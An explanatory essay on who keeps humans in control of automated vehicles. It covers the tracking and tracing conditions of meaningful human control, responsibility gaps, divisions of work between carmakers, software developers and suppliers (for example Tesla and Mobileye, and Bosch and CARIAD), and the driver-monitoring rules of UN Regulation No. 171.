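# Who Is Responsible for Keeping Humans in Control of Automated Driving: Vehicle Manufacturers, Software Developers and Suppliers

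## What does it mean for a person to stay in control of a car that drives itself?

Automated driving means that sensors, computers and software do some or all of the work of driving a road vehicle. Current products range from systems that hold a car in its lane while the driver watches the road to taxis that carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Several companies build each one. The vehicle manufacturer sells the car under its own name, a software developer (sometimes the same company) writes or trains the driving software, and component suppliers deliver the cameras, chips, brakes and monitoring units. These companies' decisions determine whether a person can still understand, supervise, override or stop the vehicle.

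Researchers on automation often use Michon's 1985 scheme, which divides driving into a strategic layer (where to go and by which route), a tactical layer (whether to overtake, when to merge) and an operational layer (steering, braking and accelerating moment to moment). SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts vehicles by how much of the driving task the machine performs, from Level 0 (none of it) to Level 5 (all of it, everywhere). Most disputes about control concern Levels 2, 3 and 4, which differ in who must watch the road and who must act when the system cannot.

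| Level | Who must watch the road? | Who must act when the system cannot? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (supervised system) | The driver, all the time | The driver, at once, with or without a warning |
| 3 | The system | The driver, after the system asks |
| 4 | The system | The system |

At Level 2 the software steers and controls speed, but the person behind the wheel is still the driver. From Level 3 upwards, hardware and software known as an automated driving system (ADS) perform the whole driving task within stated limits. These limits are the system's operational design domain, which covers the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the company designed it. A Level 3 driver may look away from the road but, as the fallback user, must be ready to resume driving when the system issues a takeover request. A Level 4 system needs no such person within its domain. If it cannot continue,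 it carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as stopping at the roadside.

Not all writers on human control distinguish Level 2 from Level 3 in the same way. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, labels Level 3 "supervised autonomy", and *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (2025) describes the Level 3 driver as staying vigilant at all times. Under the SAE definitions, that describes Level 2. The mistake matters because a driver who may read a book has different duties to other road users than a driver who must watch the road, and the company that designed the car also has different duties in each case.

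The most visible kind of control is operational control, which Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023), in *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*, define as the ability to work the vehicle's actuators, such as its steering and brakes. They point out that a driver who formally has this control may lack it in an emergency, and note that drivers need between 2 and 26 seconds to take over from automation. A manufacturer or legislature can therefore assign drivers a duty to intervene that they could not perform in the time available.

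Other people also control the car, from further away. Engineers set how closely it follows the vehicle ahead, an approval authority decides whether it may be sold, a software update can change its braking overnight, and a regulator or the manufacturer can take it out of service. Calvert calls designers, regulators and society at large "distal" controllers and the driver a "proximal" one. A software update changes every car that receives it, while a driver influences one car for a moment. But distal controllers cannot brake when a child runs into the road, so the software must already contain the right response.

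### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments adopted it without agreeing on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave it a philosophical definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They first argued that having a human "in the loop" is not enough. A person may be present and able to influence some parts of a process but not the morally important ones. The person may also lack the information to do more than push a button when a light comes on, or the psychological capacity to respond in time.

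Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on Fischer and Ravizza, two philosophers of free will, for their account of human control. Fischer and Ravizza hold people responsible for an action when the mechanism behind it responds to reasons and is the agent's own. Someone acting from a phobia fails the first requirement, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous machine as part of the mechanism through which people act, and turn the two requirements into conditions on the machine and the people around it.

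The first, the tracking condition, requires the system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. The two philosophers take a strict sense of "responsive" from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge: if the facts or the reasons were different, the system's behaviour would be different too. They illustrate a failure with a program that distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by the snow behind the wolves. It gave good results, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

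Suppose a car's software had learned to recognise pedestrians by the painted stripes of a crossing. The car would brake at every crossing, and its record might look perfect until someone stepped into the road elsewhere. Everyone involved, from the legislature to the passenger, wants the car to stop for the person, but its braking would depend on the paint. A system that satisfied the condition would slow for a person wherever they stood and drive on where there was nobody. It would also slow down if the town lowered the speed limit outside a school.

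The definition leaves open the harder question of whose reasons count. For driving, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that the system should obey all the public authority's traffic rules and some of the unwritten conventions of the road, though possibly not one driver's private reading of them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later arranged the candidates on a "proximity scale", from the driver's intention to turn here and now to a society's norms, but the scale does not settle whose reasons count. Changes to the road may also satisfy the condition, since a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists can still be under control on a road that keeps them away. Control does not guarantee good conduct. A carmaker that deliberately tuned its cars to speed would control them and be to blame for the speeding.

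The second condition is tracing. A drunk driver is incapable of driving properly when he crashes, but we hold him responsible because we can trace the crash back to his decision to drink. If somebody had secretly drugged his tea, we would hold that person responsible instead. Tracing what an autonomous system does may involve many people and software, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may rightly blame him or her for what it does.

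Between 2017 and 2021, a group of engineers, philosophers and psychologists at Delft University of Technology applied both conditions to cars, and by 2022 there was a compact version. An ADS is under meaningful human control if it behaves in accordance with the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and if one can trace any possibly dangerous event back to people with the technical, psychological and moral capabilities to answer for it. By "system" the group meant drivers, policymakers, traffic rules and machines together.

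### Hands on the wheel

A man driving a Level 2 car on a motorway might have his hands on the wheel, know that he is legally the driver, and accept that others will blame him if he crashes. Advertising and months of untroubled commuting may also have convinced him that the car will brake for a lorry standing across his lane. It will not, because the developer set the software to ignore most stationary objects at that speed so that it does not brake for bridges and road signs. He passes the second test of the tracing condition because he accepts responsibility, but fails the first because he misunderstands how the car behaves. The engineer who chose the setting, a thousand kilometres away, knows what the car will do, and she passes both tests if she also sees that a victim could rightly hold her to account.

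The carmaker might reply that the driver was in a position to understand, since the manual mentioned stationary objects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly agree, because they think users have a duty to check whether a system allows them to do what they ought to do. But designers also have a duty not to make that check impossible or unduly difficult. A sentence deep in a manual hardly fulfils that duty if buyers are told otherwise in the showroom. How far a maker must go to inform supervising drivers and hold their attention depends on the results of experiments with real drivers, which a separate section covers.

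The engineer can fail as well, if she has the knowledge but regards whatever happens on the road as the driver's business. The driver then has the sense of responsibility without the knowledge. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between weapons programmers and the commanders who use their machines, and conclude that nobody satisfies the condition. This worry seems realistic for cars. *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* reports a workshop at which eleven experts from universities, research institutes, industry and government agreed that drivers often misunderstand their role at Levels 2 and 3 and that manufacturers often overstate what their systems can do. These are the opinions of a small, invited group, and the workshop opened with a presentation on the importance of meaningful human control, so they show what specialists worry about but not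 how common the problem is.

### Responsibility gaps and the moral crumple zone

When nobody satisfies the conditions, philosophers speak of a responsibility gap. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for machines that learn. He argued that if their makers cannot predict what these machines will do, society must either stop holding people culpable for the machines' actions or stop using the machines. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the problem is older than machine learning, since large bureaucracies produce it too, and that there are at least four such gaps.

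A person is culpable when they deserve blame for wrongdoing because of what they intended, knew or controlled. A car may have a human driver, an automated system from a carmaker, digital systems from a second company, machine learning from a third and data from thousands of other drivers. Various public agencies look after the roads and standards. All these contributions together may lead to an avoidable crash for which each contributor has a legitimate excuse. The more often people can excuse themselves, the weaker their incentive to prevent the next crash.

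People ordinarily owe one another an explanation of why they did something. A gap in moral accountability arises when they cannot give one because they rely on an opaque system. For example, a doctor may be unable to explain a diagnosis that software produced, and an engineer may be unable to tell a colleague why the car swerved. Public accountability is the corresponding duty of officials to citizens. It suffers when a government relies on private software whose workings the supplier will not disclose. A vehicle authority would fail in this duty if it could not explain why it had approved a driving system.

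Active responsibility is the duty to promote certain goals and prevent harm before anything has gone wrong. A gap opens when people do not recognise that duty or cannot bring themselves to fulfil it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a technology manager who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that their side effects are not her concern. This is probably the most important of the four gaps for control over cars, because the other three concern questions asked after the event.

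Some philosophers doubt that these gaps deserve so much attention. Simpson and Müller observe that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and that society accepts this if the builders took every reasonable precaution and kept the risk to each person as low as feasible. The same could hold for automated cars. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci grant that some gaps in culpability are tolerable, but object that people still dispute what counts as a reasonable precaution for learning systems, while they know what it is for bridges. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept itself is defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

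Blame does not always disappear, and sometimes it falls on whoever is closest. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) takes her term from the part of a car's body that buckles in a collision to protect the people inside. She argues that the human operator of a complex automated system may instead protect the technology and those who built it, by absorbing the moral and legal blame.

One of Elish's main cases is the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, and they shut off pumps that would have cooled the core. Newspapers blamed human error. The poor design of the control room, and the managers who had let a recurring fault in the filters continue, received much less attention.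 Elish opens the article with the Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. A safety driver was at the wheel and faced a possible charge of vehicular manslaughter when Elish was writing. Her cases show that the pattern occurs, but they are little evidence of how often, because she chose them to illustrate it.

The same crash can create both a responsibility gap and a moral crumple zone. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that when no one can legitimately be blamed, people may look for a scapegoat, and the driver on the motorway, with his hands on the wheel, is an easy one.

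### Can anyone measure it?

The main objection to this approach is that it is too abstract to apply. Calvert cites Ekelhof, who wrote in 2019 that abstract concepts are of little use if they ignore the setting in which people must apply them, and Horowitz and Scharre, who in 2015 criticised the continued use of a term that had neither an agreed meaning nor a clear route into practice. An approval authority can measure a car's braking distance, but it cannot measure whether an engineer has a "proper moral understanding". The experts at the 2025 workshop likewise complained of a lack of clear legal guidance on how to build meaningful human control into an ADS or assess it.

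Cummings, also in 2019, argued more radically that because people make mistakes with automation and machines outperform them at various tasks, authorities should certify machines for those tasks instead of relying on human control. Calvert answers that certification is human control at a distance, because the certifier is a person in the chain. That seems right, but the concept rules out fewer systems as more kinds of involvement count as control.

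The Delft researchers tried to meet the objection with numbers. Their "evaluation cascade" for the tracing condition rates each potential controller of a car, on a six-point scale, for four things: exerting operational control, being involved at all, being able to understand and use the system, and understanding one's own moral responsibility for it. The score for each item is the highest that any one controller reaches, and the final score is the lowest of the four. If *s(i, k)* is the rating of controller *i* on item *k*, the result is

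min over *k* of ( max over *i* of *s(i, k)* ).

A car that either a human or the software could drive scored 5 and 4 on the first two items and 2 on each of the last two, so its overall score was 2 out of 5.

The ratings are subjective, as the researchers acknowledge. The calculation is also weak because the highest rating on each item can come from a different person. In the motorway case, the driver's sense of responsibility and the engineer's knowledge would produce a high score, although the 2018 condition requires both from the same person. The calculation would therefore miss the gap that the condition was meant to expose.

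Tracking is harder still to quantify. Calvert and Mecacci simulated an automated car that gradually learns to overtake a cyclist on a city street while balancing safety against arriving on time. They could write equations for that one situation, using assumptions where they had little evidence, but had no way to express how a society's values change the risks it accepts. Veluwenkamp (2022) thinks the theory's concepts need some repair first, and *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* tries to resolve an ambiguity in the theory. So far, the two conditions work better as questions for a design team (who knew the limits of this system, and did that person expect to answer for them?) than as a threshold a regulator could enforce.

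### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Separating responsibility, accountability and liability helps in dividing work between companies, though people often use the words interchangeably and philosophers do not always distinguish them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, for example, count accountability as one form of responsibility. Responsibility is a duty to do something, such as a developer's duty to test its software against stationary lorries. Accountability is a duty to explain what one did and to answer for it. In Mark Bovens's definition, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci adopt for public bodies, an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For a carmaker, the forum might be a safety agency or a parliamentary committee. Liability is a legal duty to pay or to undergo punishment.

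Different kinds of legal liability involve very different amounts of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that strict liability, under which a party pays without proof of fault, presupposes only a fairly simple causal connection with the harm. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A legislature can therefore make a carmaker pay for a crash that none of its employees could have foreseen, and victims may welcome this. But making the carmaker pay does not give anyone the understanding that the tracing condition requires. Participants in the 2025 workshop similarly distinguished nominal liability from real responsibility, and warned that a problem may persist after the law has made someone answerable for it.

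In the motorway example, the developer's responsibility began when its engineer chose the setting for stationary objects, perhaps years before the crash. Its accountability begins when an investigator asks why she chose that setting, and the company will struggle to answer if it kept no record of the decision. Depending on the country, the carmaker, the developer, the driver or several of them together may be liable, and in some legal systems their liability does not depend on whether any of them understood what the car was going to do.

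## Which companies build the system, and which of them decide how much control the driver keeps?

The engineer in the motorway example could have worked for the carmaker, a software developer or a parts supplier. Carmakers obtain driving software in several ways, and the company that writes it may have no say over how long drivers can take their hands off the wheel or what salespeople call the product.

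### Who builds what

Tesla makes both the car and its driving technology, as the trade publication FreightWaves notes in *Autonomous trucking faces growing product liability risks*. After a crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's supervised system, investigators know which company wrote the driving software but must still find out who at Tesla chose the settings.

Other carmakers buy the driving software. In September 2026, Mercedes-Benz signed an agreement to put the AI Driver of Wayve, a British developer, into production cars within two years (Lambert, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars*). Nissan has also chosen Wayve's software for its next-generation ProPILOT driver assistance, which it plans to launch in Japan in fiscal year 2027. The French supplier Valeo will integrate that software with Valeo's own hardware and software (Leggett, 2026, *Valeo selected by Nissan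 as partner for ProPILOT*). In its prototypes, Nissan also used its own perception technology, which relies on lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. S&P Global's *Nissan unveils ProPILOT featuring AI in Ariya prototypes for urban navigation* lists eleven cameras, five radars and one lidar on each car.

From 2022 until July 2026, Volkswagen's software subsidiary CARIAD and Bosch, a large car-parts supplier, jointly developed the software for a Level 2 system that both companies may now use.

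A developer can also fit its system to another company's vehicle and run it as a service. In March 2026, Wayve, Uber and Nissan announced that they would prepare a robotaxi pilot in Tokyo for late 2026, if the authorities agree. Nissan supplies the base vehicle, a LEAF, Wayve supplies the driving software, and Uber supplies the platform that finds passengers. A licensed taxi company is also a partner, and each car will at first carry a trained safety operator. Nissan also works with Wayve on ProPILOT, but it probably has less say over the taxi than over a ProPILOT car that it sells to a driver under its own name.

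In trucking, one company typically builds the truck, another writes the software and a fleet operates the vehicle. Volvo's VNL Autonomous truck runs on software from either of two competing developers, Aurora and Waabi. Aurora's software drives it between Dallas and Oklahoma City under human supervision, as Truck News reported in *Aurora expands autonomous truck networks with Volvo, McLane*. Waabi's software drives it for a customer in Texas, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Volvo, Waabi Start Commercial Autonomous Operations in Texas* (2026). A motorist beside the truck can therefore learn little from its brand about how it will behave. The roles of developer and fleet also sometimes overlap, since Aurora has owned some of the trucks its software drives.

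### The decisions that determine control

Under each arrangement somebody has to settle the same few questions. Carmakers and suppliers rarely publish their contracts, so outsiders have to infer who settles them from announcements, disputes and the behaviour of the products. The usual division appears to be roughly this:

| Decision | Who usually decides | Who usually only supplies information |
|---|---|---|
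| Where the system may be switched on | Vehicle manufacturer | Software developer (roads, speeds and weather it has tested); sensor suppliers (range, performance in rain or glare) |
| How the car measures attention | Vehicle manufacturer | Supplier of the monitoring unit (what it detects, how often it errs) |
| When and how warnings come | Vehicle manufacturer | Software developer (how early the software can detect that it is reaching a limit) |
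| How the driver overrides the system | Vehicle manufacturer | Brake and steering suppliers (force needed, delay) |
| What happens if nobody responds | Vehicle manufacturer; the software developer in a driverless truck or taxi | Brake and steering suppliers (what still works after a fault) |
| What the product is called | Vehicle manufacturer | Software developer and component suppliers (what the system cannot do) |
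| Who can change any of this by remote update | Vehicle manufacturer; often the software developer in a driverless fleet | Software developer (the new version and its test results), where the manufacturer releases the update |

A carmaker that buys a complete driving system still approves these choices, but it may receive many of them as the developer's default settings. An employee who approves a warning time that she cannot evaluate has the authority to decide but lacks the understanding that the tracing condition requires. Information from the developer solves this problem only if someone at the carmaker can judge it. Suppliers may also sell safety evidence as a product. *Shaping the standard*, by the European suppliers' association CLEPA, lists validation tools and safety evidence for the whole life of a vehicle, alongside sensors and control software, among the products that the UN's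 new rules on automated driving systems create opportunities for suppliers to sell.

The company that builds the vehicle can influence whether a person sits in the driver's seat even when it writes none of the software. In May 2025, soon after Aurora began hauling freight without drivers, the truck maker PACCAR asked it to put a person back in the driver's seat. Aurora wrote that PACCAR made the request because of "certain prototype parts" in the base vehicle. Aurora considered the change unnecessary but complied. It cited its safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe, which rested on nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests. PACCAR declined to comment, according to Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025), so its reasons are known only from Aurora's account.

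PACCAR had enough influence to put an observer behind the wheel of Aurora's truck, but this gave nobody more control, because the observer would not operate it. Lockridge (2026) reports in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* that, according to an Aurora spokesperson, observers could sit anywhere because they do not interact with the truck while it drives itself. In July 2026 Aurora launched its next trucks, which International builds and the engineering company Roush fits out, with nobody behind the wheel.

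### Tesla and Mobileye

A component supplier had less success with a carmaker. Mobileye, an Israeli company, provided the EyeQ3 chip and the software that interpreted camera images in the first version of Tesla's Autopilot. According to a Mobileye statement of 16 September 2016, which Electrek reprinted in *Mobileye responds to the Tesla Autopilot drama again, only partly refutes claims* (2016), its chairman, Amnon Shashua, raised safety concerns with Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, from May 2015 about drivers using Autopilot with their hands off the wheel. By Mobileye's account, Musk confirmed when they met that drivers would have to keep their hands on the wheel, but Tesla released Autopilot with a hands-free mode late in 2015. Mobileye said it then tried to gain more control over the project and failed.

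Drivers could take their hands off the wheel at motorway speeds for several minutes, and some posted videos of this. Musk worried publicly about people doing "crazy things", and Tesla added limits in January 2016. On 7 May the driver of a Model S died when the car drove into a lorry in Florida with Autopilot switched on. Tesla said that neither he nor Autopilot had detected the white side of the trailer against a bright sky. Mobileye said that Tesla blamed the camera and then the radar, and that this convinced Mobileye the relationship could not continue.

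On 26 July Shashua told financial analysts that Mobileye would not work with Tesla beyond the EyeQ3. He spoke of the company's reputation and the need for a very high level of safety, IndustryWeek reported in *Mobileye Parts Ways with Tesla* (2016). On the same call, he also spoke of where Mobileye wanted to put its resources. In September he was blunter, telling Reuters that Autopilot was "pushing the envelope in terms of safety" in an interview that Fortune ran as *Mobileye Says It and Tesla Are Never Ever Getting Back Together* (2016). He said the system was a driver-assistance system that could not safely handle every possible crash situation, and that Tesla boasted of its abilities while telling drivers to hold the wheel.

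Tesla replied that it had never described Autopilot as autonomous and had continuously reminded drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. It attributed the split to a commercial dispute. According to a Tesla spokeswoman's account in Fortune's *Tesla Responds in Spat With Former Partner Mobileye* (2016), Mobileye learned that Tesla was developing its own vision system and tried to make it abandon that work, pay more and use Mobileye's products in future cars. When Tesla refused, she said, Mobileye stopped supporting future hardware and then presented the dispute as a matter of safety. Mobileye called Tesla's allegations incorrect and said that it knew little about Tesla's vision work, but Electrek pointed out that the statement did not address the alleged threat to cut off the supply of chips.

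Neither account has much independent support. Mobileye gave its version in a securities filing, where a listed company risks legal trouble for misleading investors. However, Fortune's *Mobileye Says It Warned Tesla Against Enabling ‘Hands-Free’ Driving* (2016) reports that Reuters could not verify that the exchanges with Musk took place, and Mobileye offered no further evidence. Both companies may have been telling the truth, since a supplier can have sound safety objections and a commercial grievance against the same customer.

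Tesla decided how long drivers could take their hands off the wheel, and only Tesla could change that limit, which it did by remote update. On 11 September 2016 it announced that drivers who ignored the warnings would temporarily lose the use of Autopilot, although they could still take their hands off for up to three minutes while following another car at motorway speeds. Musk said that drivers tended to ignore the audible warnings as they grew used to the system, and that the changes would probably have prevented the death in Florida.

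Mobileye supplied collision-detection systems to 27 carmakers and held about 70 per cent of the market, while Tesla accounted for only 2 per cent of its revenue, according to Globes' *Mobileye to end cooperation with Tesla*. Mobileye could afford to lose Tesla as a customer. It could warn Tesla, refuse to supply the next generation, and tell the public, but it could not remove the hands-free mode from a car that another company designed and sold. Mobileye's filing came sixteen months after the first warning it describes and four months after the crash.

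Stopping work on the existing cars would have been a stronger threat, but it would have endangered drivers who depended on Mobileye's part of the system, which a supplier that takes safety seriously can hardly do. Shashua promised in July to "support and maintain" the current Autopilot, including an upgrade to crash avoidance and automatic steering, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Automotive tech firm Mobileye will end its partnership with Tesla* (2016). The law may still hold a supplier responsible for its part, but Mobileye lacked the authority to reduce the risk it understood.

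### Who looks after jointly written software?

Bosch and CARIAD ended their Automated Driving Alliance on 1 July 2026. CARIAD (2026) presented the end as a success, with a Level 2 system that would work in both small and expensive cars and allow hands-free driving in its most advanced form. The German newspaper *Bild* had reported that Volkswagen pulled out because the technology was still not competitive after an investment of €1.5 billion, and that Volkswagen would now buy automated driving technology from outside (dpa, *VW und Bosch beenden Allianz beim automatisierten Fahren*, Rhein-Zeitung). Volkswagen said that the partners would not continue into Level 3. It plans to start building the small electric ID.EVERY1 with the alliance's software in 2027, and Bosch has orders from other carmakers.

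Both companies keep access to the intellectual property and data they created together, and each may develop the system further, so there will in effect be two versions of the same software. Each company will presumably maintain its own, but in their joint announcement they did not explain who must repair a fault in the part they share, or whether one must tell the other about it.

Suppose that in 2029 a Bosch engineer working on another carmaker's model finds that the software misjudges the distance to motorcycles at dusk, and she corrects Bosch's version. Thousands of Volkswagens may have the same fault, but nobody at Volkswagen will know unless Bosch has to report it or chooses to. The other carmaker depends on Bosch even more, because it took no part in writing the software and relies on Bosch to find the fault. The companies may have settled all this in a private contract, such as a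 development interface agreement, the standard document carmakers and suppliers use to divide safety work. An approval authority or a car owner cannot tell from the announcement whether they did.

Companies can lose knowledge when engineers leave as well as when contracts end. If the engineers who chose a braking threshold in 2024 move to other jobs, both companies may own the code while neither employs anyone who remembers why they chose it. CARIAD's works council objected to the decision partly for this reason, arguing that know-how comes from doing the work and cannot be bought in. The council also had jobs to defend, but this does not make its argument wrong. A carmaker that stops developing driving software will find it harder to question the software it buys.

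### One network, several suppliers

In a conventional driving system, separate programs do separate jobs. Suppose that one supplier's program *D* turns camera images *x* into a list of objects *z*, and another company's program *P* turns the list into steering and braking commands *y*:

*z = D(x)*, then *y = P(z)*

After a crash, engineers can compare the list with what was on the road. They can also give *P* a corrected list and rerun the scene. If the car now brakes, the fault was in *D*; if not, *P* has a fault of its own. In 2016, Tesla blamed first the camera and then the radar, which were at least separate parts.

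A system trained as a single network has only one step:

*y = N(x; θ)*

Here *θ* stands for a very large set of numbers. During training, a computer compares the network's output with a desired output, such as what a human driver did in the same scene, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the difference. The trained network need not produce a list of objects between its input and output, so engineers may have nothing to inspect or correct. A failure to brake might come from too few night-time scenes in the data, an unsuitable training target, or a camera whose images differ slightly from those used in training. The company that collected the data, the developer and the camera supplier could each show that its contribution met its specification.

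"End-to-end" can also describe a system made of several modules. CARIAD used the phrase for the system it planned with Bosch, but still referred to the modules within it. Modules trained together remain distinct, but each adapts to the errors of the others. For example, a planning module may learn to compensate for a detection module that places cyclists too far away. If the supplier then corrects the distances, the car may start to brake unnecessarily.

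Attribution is harder in such systems but still possible. Engineers can replay a recorded scene with a different camera image, or with an object removed, and see whether the car behaves differently. They can also train the network to output the objects it has detected, though this output may not reflect what caused the steering. Using a single developer's network can even make responsibility easier to assign, because that developer answers for everything between the image and the steering command, leaving only the inputs, installation and settings in dispute. In Nissan's prototypes, the separate lidar perception could provide an independent record of what was on the road. But someone must also make a further decision about control in advance, which is whether the lidar or Wayve's network prevails when their results conflict about an obstacle.

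Both difficulties could arise with the two versions of the Bosch and CARIAD software. Programmers who keep proper records can trace a line of ordinary code to its author and date. But if each company keeps training its own copy of a shared neural network, the training changes numbers throughout it, and after a few rounds neither company could say with confidence whether a mistake came from their joint work or from its own later work.

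## What must a maker do to keep a supervising driver able to step in?

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* that supervised driving creates a tension, because drivers remain legally responsible while controlling the car less. To intervene, a driver must be looking at the road, realise that the car will not deal with what lies ahead, and have time and a clear way to take over. Carmakers have focused mostly on checking where drivers look, because a camera can measure that.

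### Drivers who looked and still crashed

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), by Trent Victor and colleagues in a team led from Volvo Cars, reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. Each drove with a very reliable assistance system for about half an hour before the car in front pulled aside and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had also tried explicitly telling drivers about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) hit the object while looking at it.

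Victor and colleagues concluded that engagement partly means understanding that one needs to act. A driver who has watched a car brake correctly for half an hour expects it to brake again, and he may discover his mistake too late. The 28 per cent figure comes from a staged surprise on a closed track, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens on motorways. The experiment does show that an eye-tracking camera can rate a driver as fully attentive seconds before a crash.

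Many cars on sale in early 2024 did not monitor even the driver's eyes well. In March 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, rated the safeguards of 14 partially automated systems. It looked for monitoring of both gaze and hands, warnings that escalate quickly, a procedure for drivers who do not respond, and steering that lets the driver steer too without switching the system off. It rated eleven systems poor, including Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, two marginal, one, from Lexus, acceptable, and none good. The ratings assess the systems' design, not their crash records, and may not apply to current cars because carmakers have since changed their software.

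Later in 2024 IIHS researchers published a study of 14 people who drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. The drivers set off 3,858 attention warnings over about 12,000 miles on Autopilot, and they usually ended a warning within seconds by nudging the wheel. They learnt how to stop the warnings from escalating, but that does not mean they learnt to pay attention.

George and colleagues at Delft University of Technology tested how the way a car shares steering with its driver affects the driver's reactions and sense of control, which monitoring does not measure. Their 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, wore virtual-reality headsets and steered along a rural road at a fixed 50 km/h, overtaking slower vehicles while traffic approached in the opposite lane. In each of eight automated runs, the automation at some point steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. Four runs used haptic shared control,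 in which the driver and the automation both applied force to the wheel throughout. The other four used traded control, in which the automation gave way when the driver turned the wheel firmly enough and resumed steering after the driver stopped intervening.

With shared control, the drivers reacted faster (by about 1.3 standard deviations), kept a larger time margin from the motorcyclist and needed less force. This suggests that a maker can help drivers by keeping them involved in the steering. But the experiment was small, and nearly all the participants were young. They also knew that the automation might fail, and it failed in every run, whereas a driver on a motorway may go months without a failure. George and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence for a method of evaluation.

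The researchers had also predicted 15 links between what drivers did and how they felt. The data confirmed one, that the more a driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. Participants tended to feel more in control when they reacted later, the opposite of what the researchers expected, possibly because a late reaction requires a bigger, more noticeable correction. The car did not adapt to individual drivers, so the feeling of being understood came entirely from how the steering was tuned. Asking customers whether they feel in control therefore cannot show a carmaker that they are able to step in.

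### What UN Regulation No. 171 requires

The main international rules for Level 2 are in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). UNECE's vehicle rules apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom and many other countries, but not in the United States. The regulation took effect on 22 September 2024 and refers to Level 2 systems as driver control assistance systems. The vehicle manufacturer or its authorised representative must apply for approval, so a carmaker that buys its software from a developer still has to satisfy the approval authority itself.

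The system must be off whenever the car starts, and it may become active only if the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened and the car can monitor the driver. It must then check whether the driver is "motorically" disengaged, meaning the driver's hands have left the wheel, or visually disengaged, meaning the driver's eyes or head point away from the areas that matter for driving. The manufacturer defines those areas but may not include the dashboard. A driver counts as visually engaged again only after looking back for at least 200 milliseconds, and the manufacturer must also deal with drivers who keep glancing away briefly.

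The following time limits apply above 10 km/h when a driver looks away and does not react. The distances assume a speed of 130 km/h.

| Time since the driver looked away | What the system must have done by then | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Asked the driver to look at the road, normally with a visual signal plus sound or vibration | 180 m |
| 8 seconds | Made the request more intense, with sound or vibration | 290 m |
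| 13 seconds | Told the driver to take over the steering, or the steering and speed, at once | 470 m |
| 18 seconds | Begun to bring the car to a safe stop | 650 m |

These are upper limits, and a manufacturer may warn earlier or skip stages. The original rules are more lenient about hands off the wheel. The first request must come within 5 seconds, or within 10 if the system can confirm that the driver is watching the road. A louder or vibrating request must follow within another 10 seconds, and the safe stop within 10 seconds of that, so up to 30 seconds may pass before the stop.

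The system makes the safe stop using a risk mitigation function, which UNECE regulates separately. On a motorway, cars that can change lanes once the driver confirms must also be able to move towards a slower or emergency lane when it is safe. If drivers fail to respond more than once, the manufacturer must at least prevent them from switching the system on again until they restart the car.

The sequence limits how long a driver can ignore the road, but a car at 130 km/h can cover 180 metres before the first request, and a stationary lorry may be nearer than that. Other provisions therefore cover how the driver overrides the system. The driver must be able to switch it off at any time, braking or steering must take priority over it, and overriding the steering must take no more than 50 newtons of force, roughly what it takes to lift a five-kilogram bag. Manufacturers must also design the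 system so that a driver has time to react to its actions, including its failures, and can control them.

The regulation also covers what manufacturers tell buyers. They must provide free, easily accessible information, in terms a layperson can follow, on what the system can do, its limits and what the driver must do. This material, including videos and websites, may not describe the system in a way that would mislead customers about its capabilities or level of automation. In the introduction, UNECE adds that manufacturers should not advertise with terms that national authorities consider misleading, but this wording is weaker than that of the binding paragraphs. UNECE also admits that no authority can guarantee that drivers read or understand the material.

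After approval, manufacturers must tell the authority as soon as practical about any crash they learn of in which someone needed medical help or an airbag opened, if the system was on at the time or in the five seconds before. The five-second window keeps manufacturers from leaving out crashes in which the software switched itself off just before impact. At least once a year they must also report, among other things, how often cars had to stop because the driver was unresponsive.

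The most serious objection to this approach is in UNECE's own introduction, which states that the better the system, the more drivers are likely to trust it and the less they supervise it, and that current monitoring cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement". In Victor's experiments, some drivers looked at the obstacle and still hit it, and they would have passed every check on eyes and hands.

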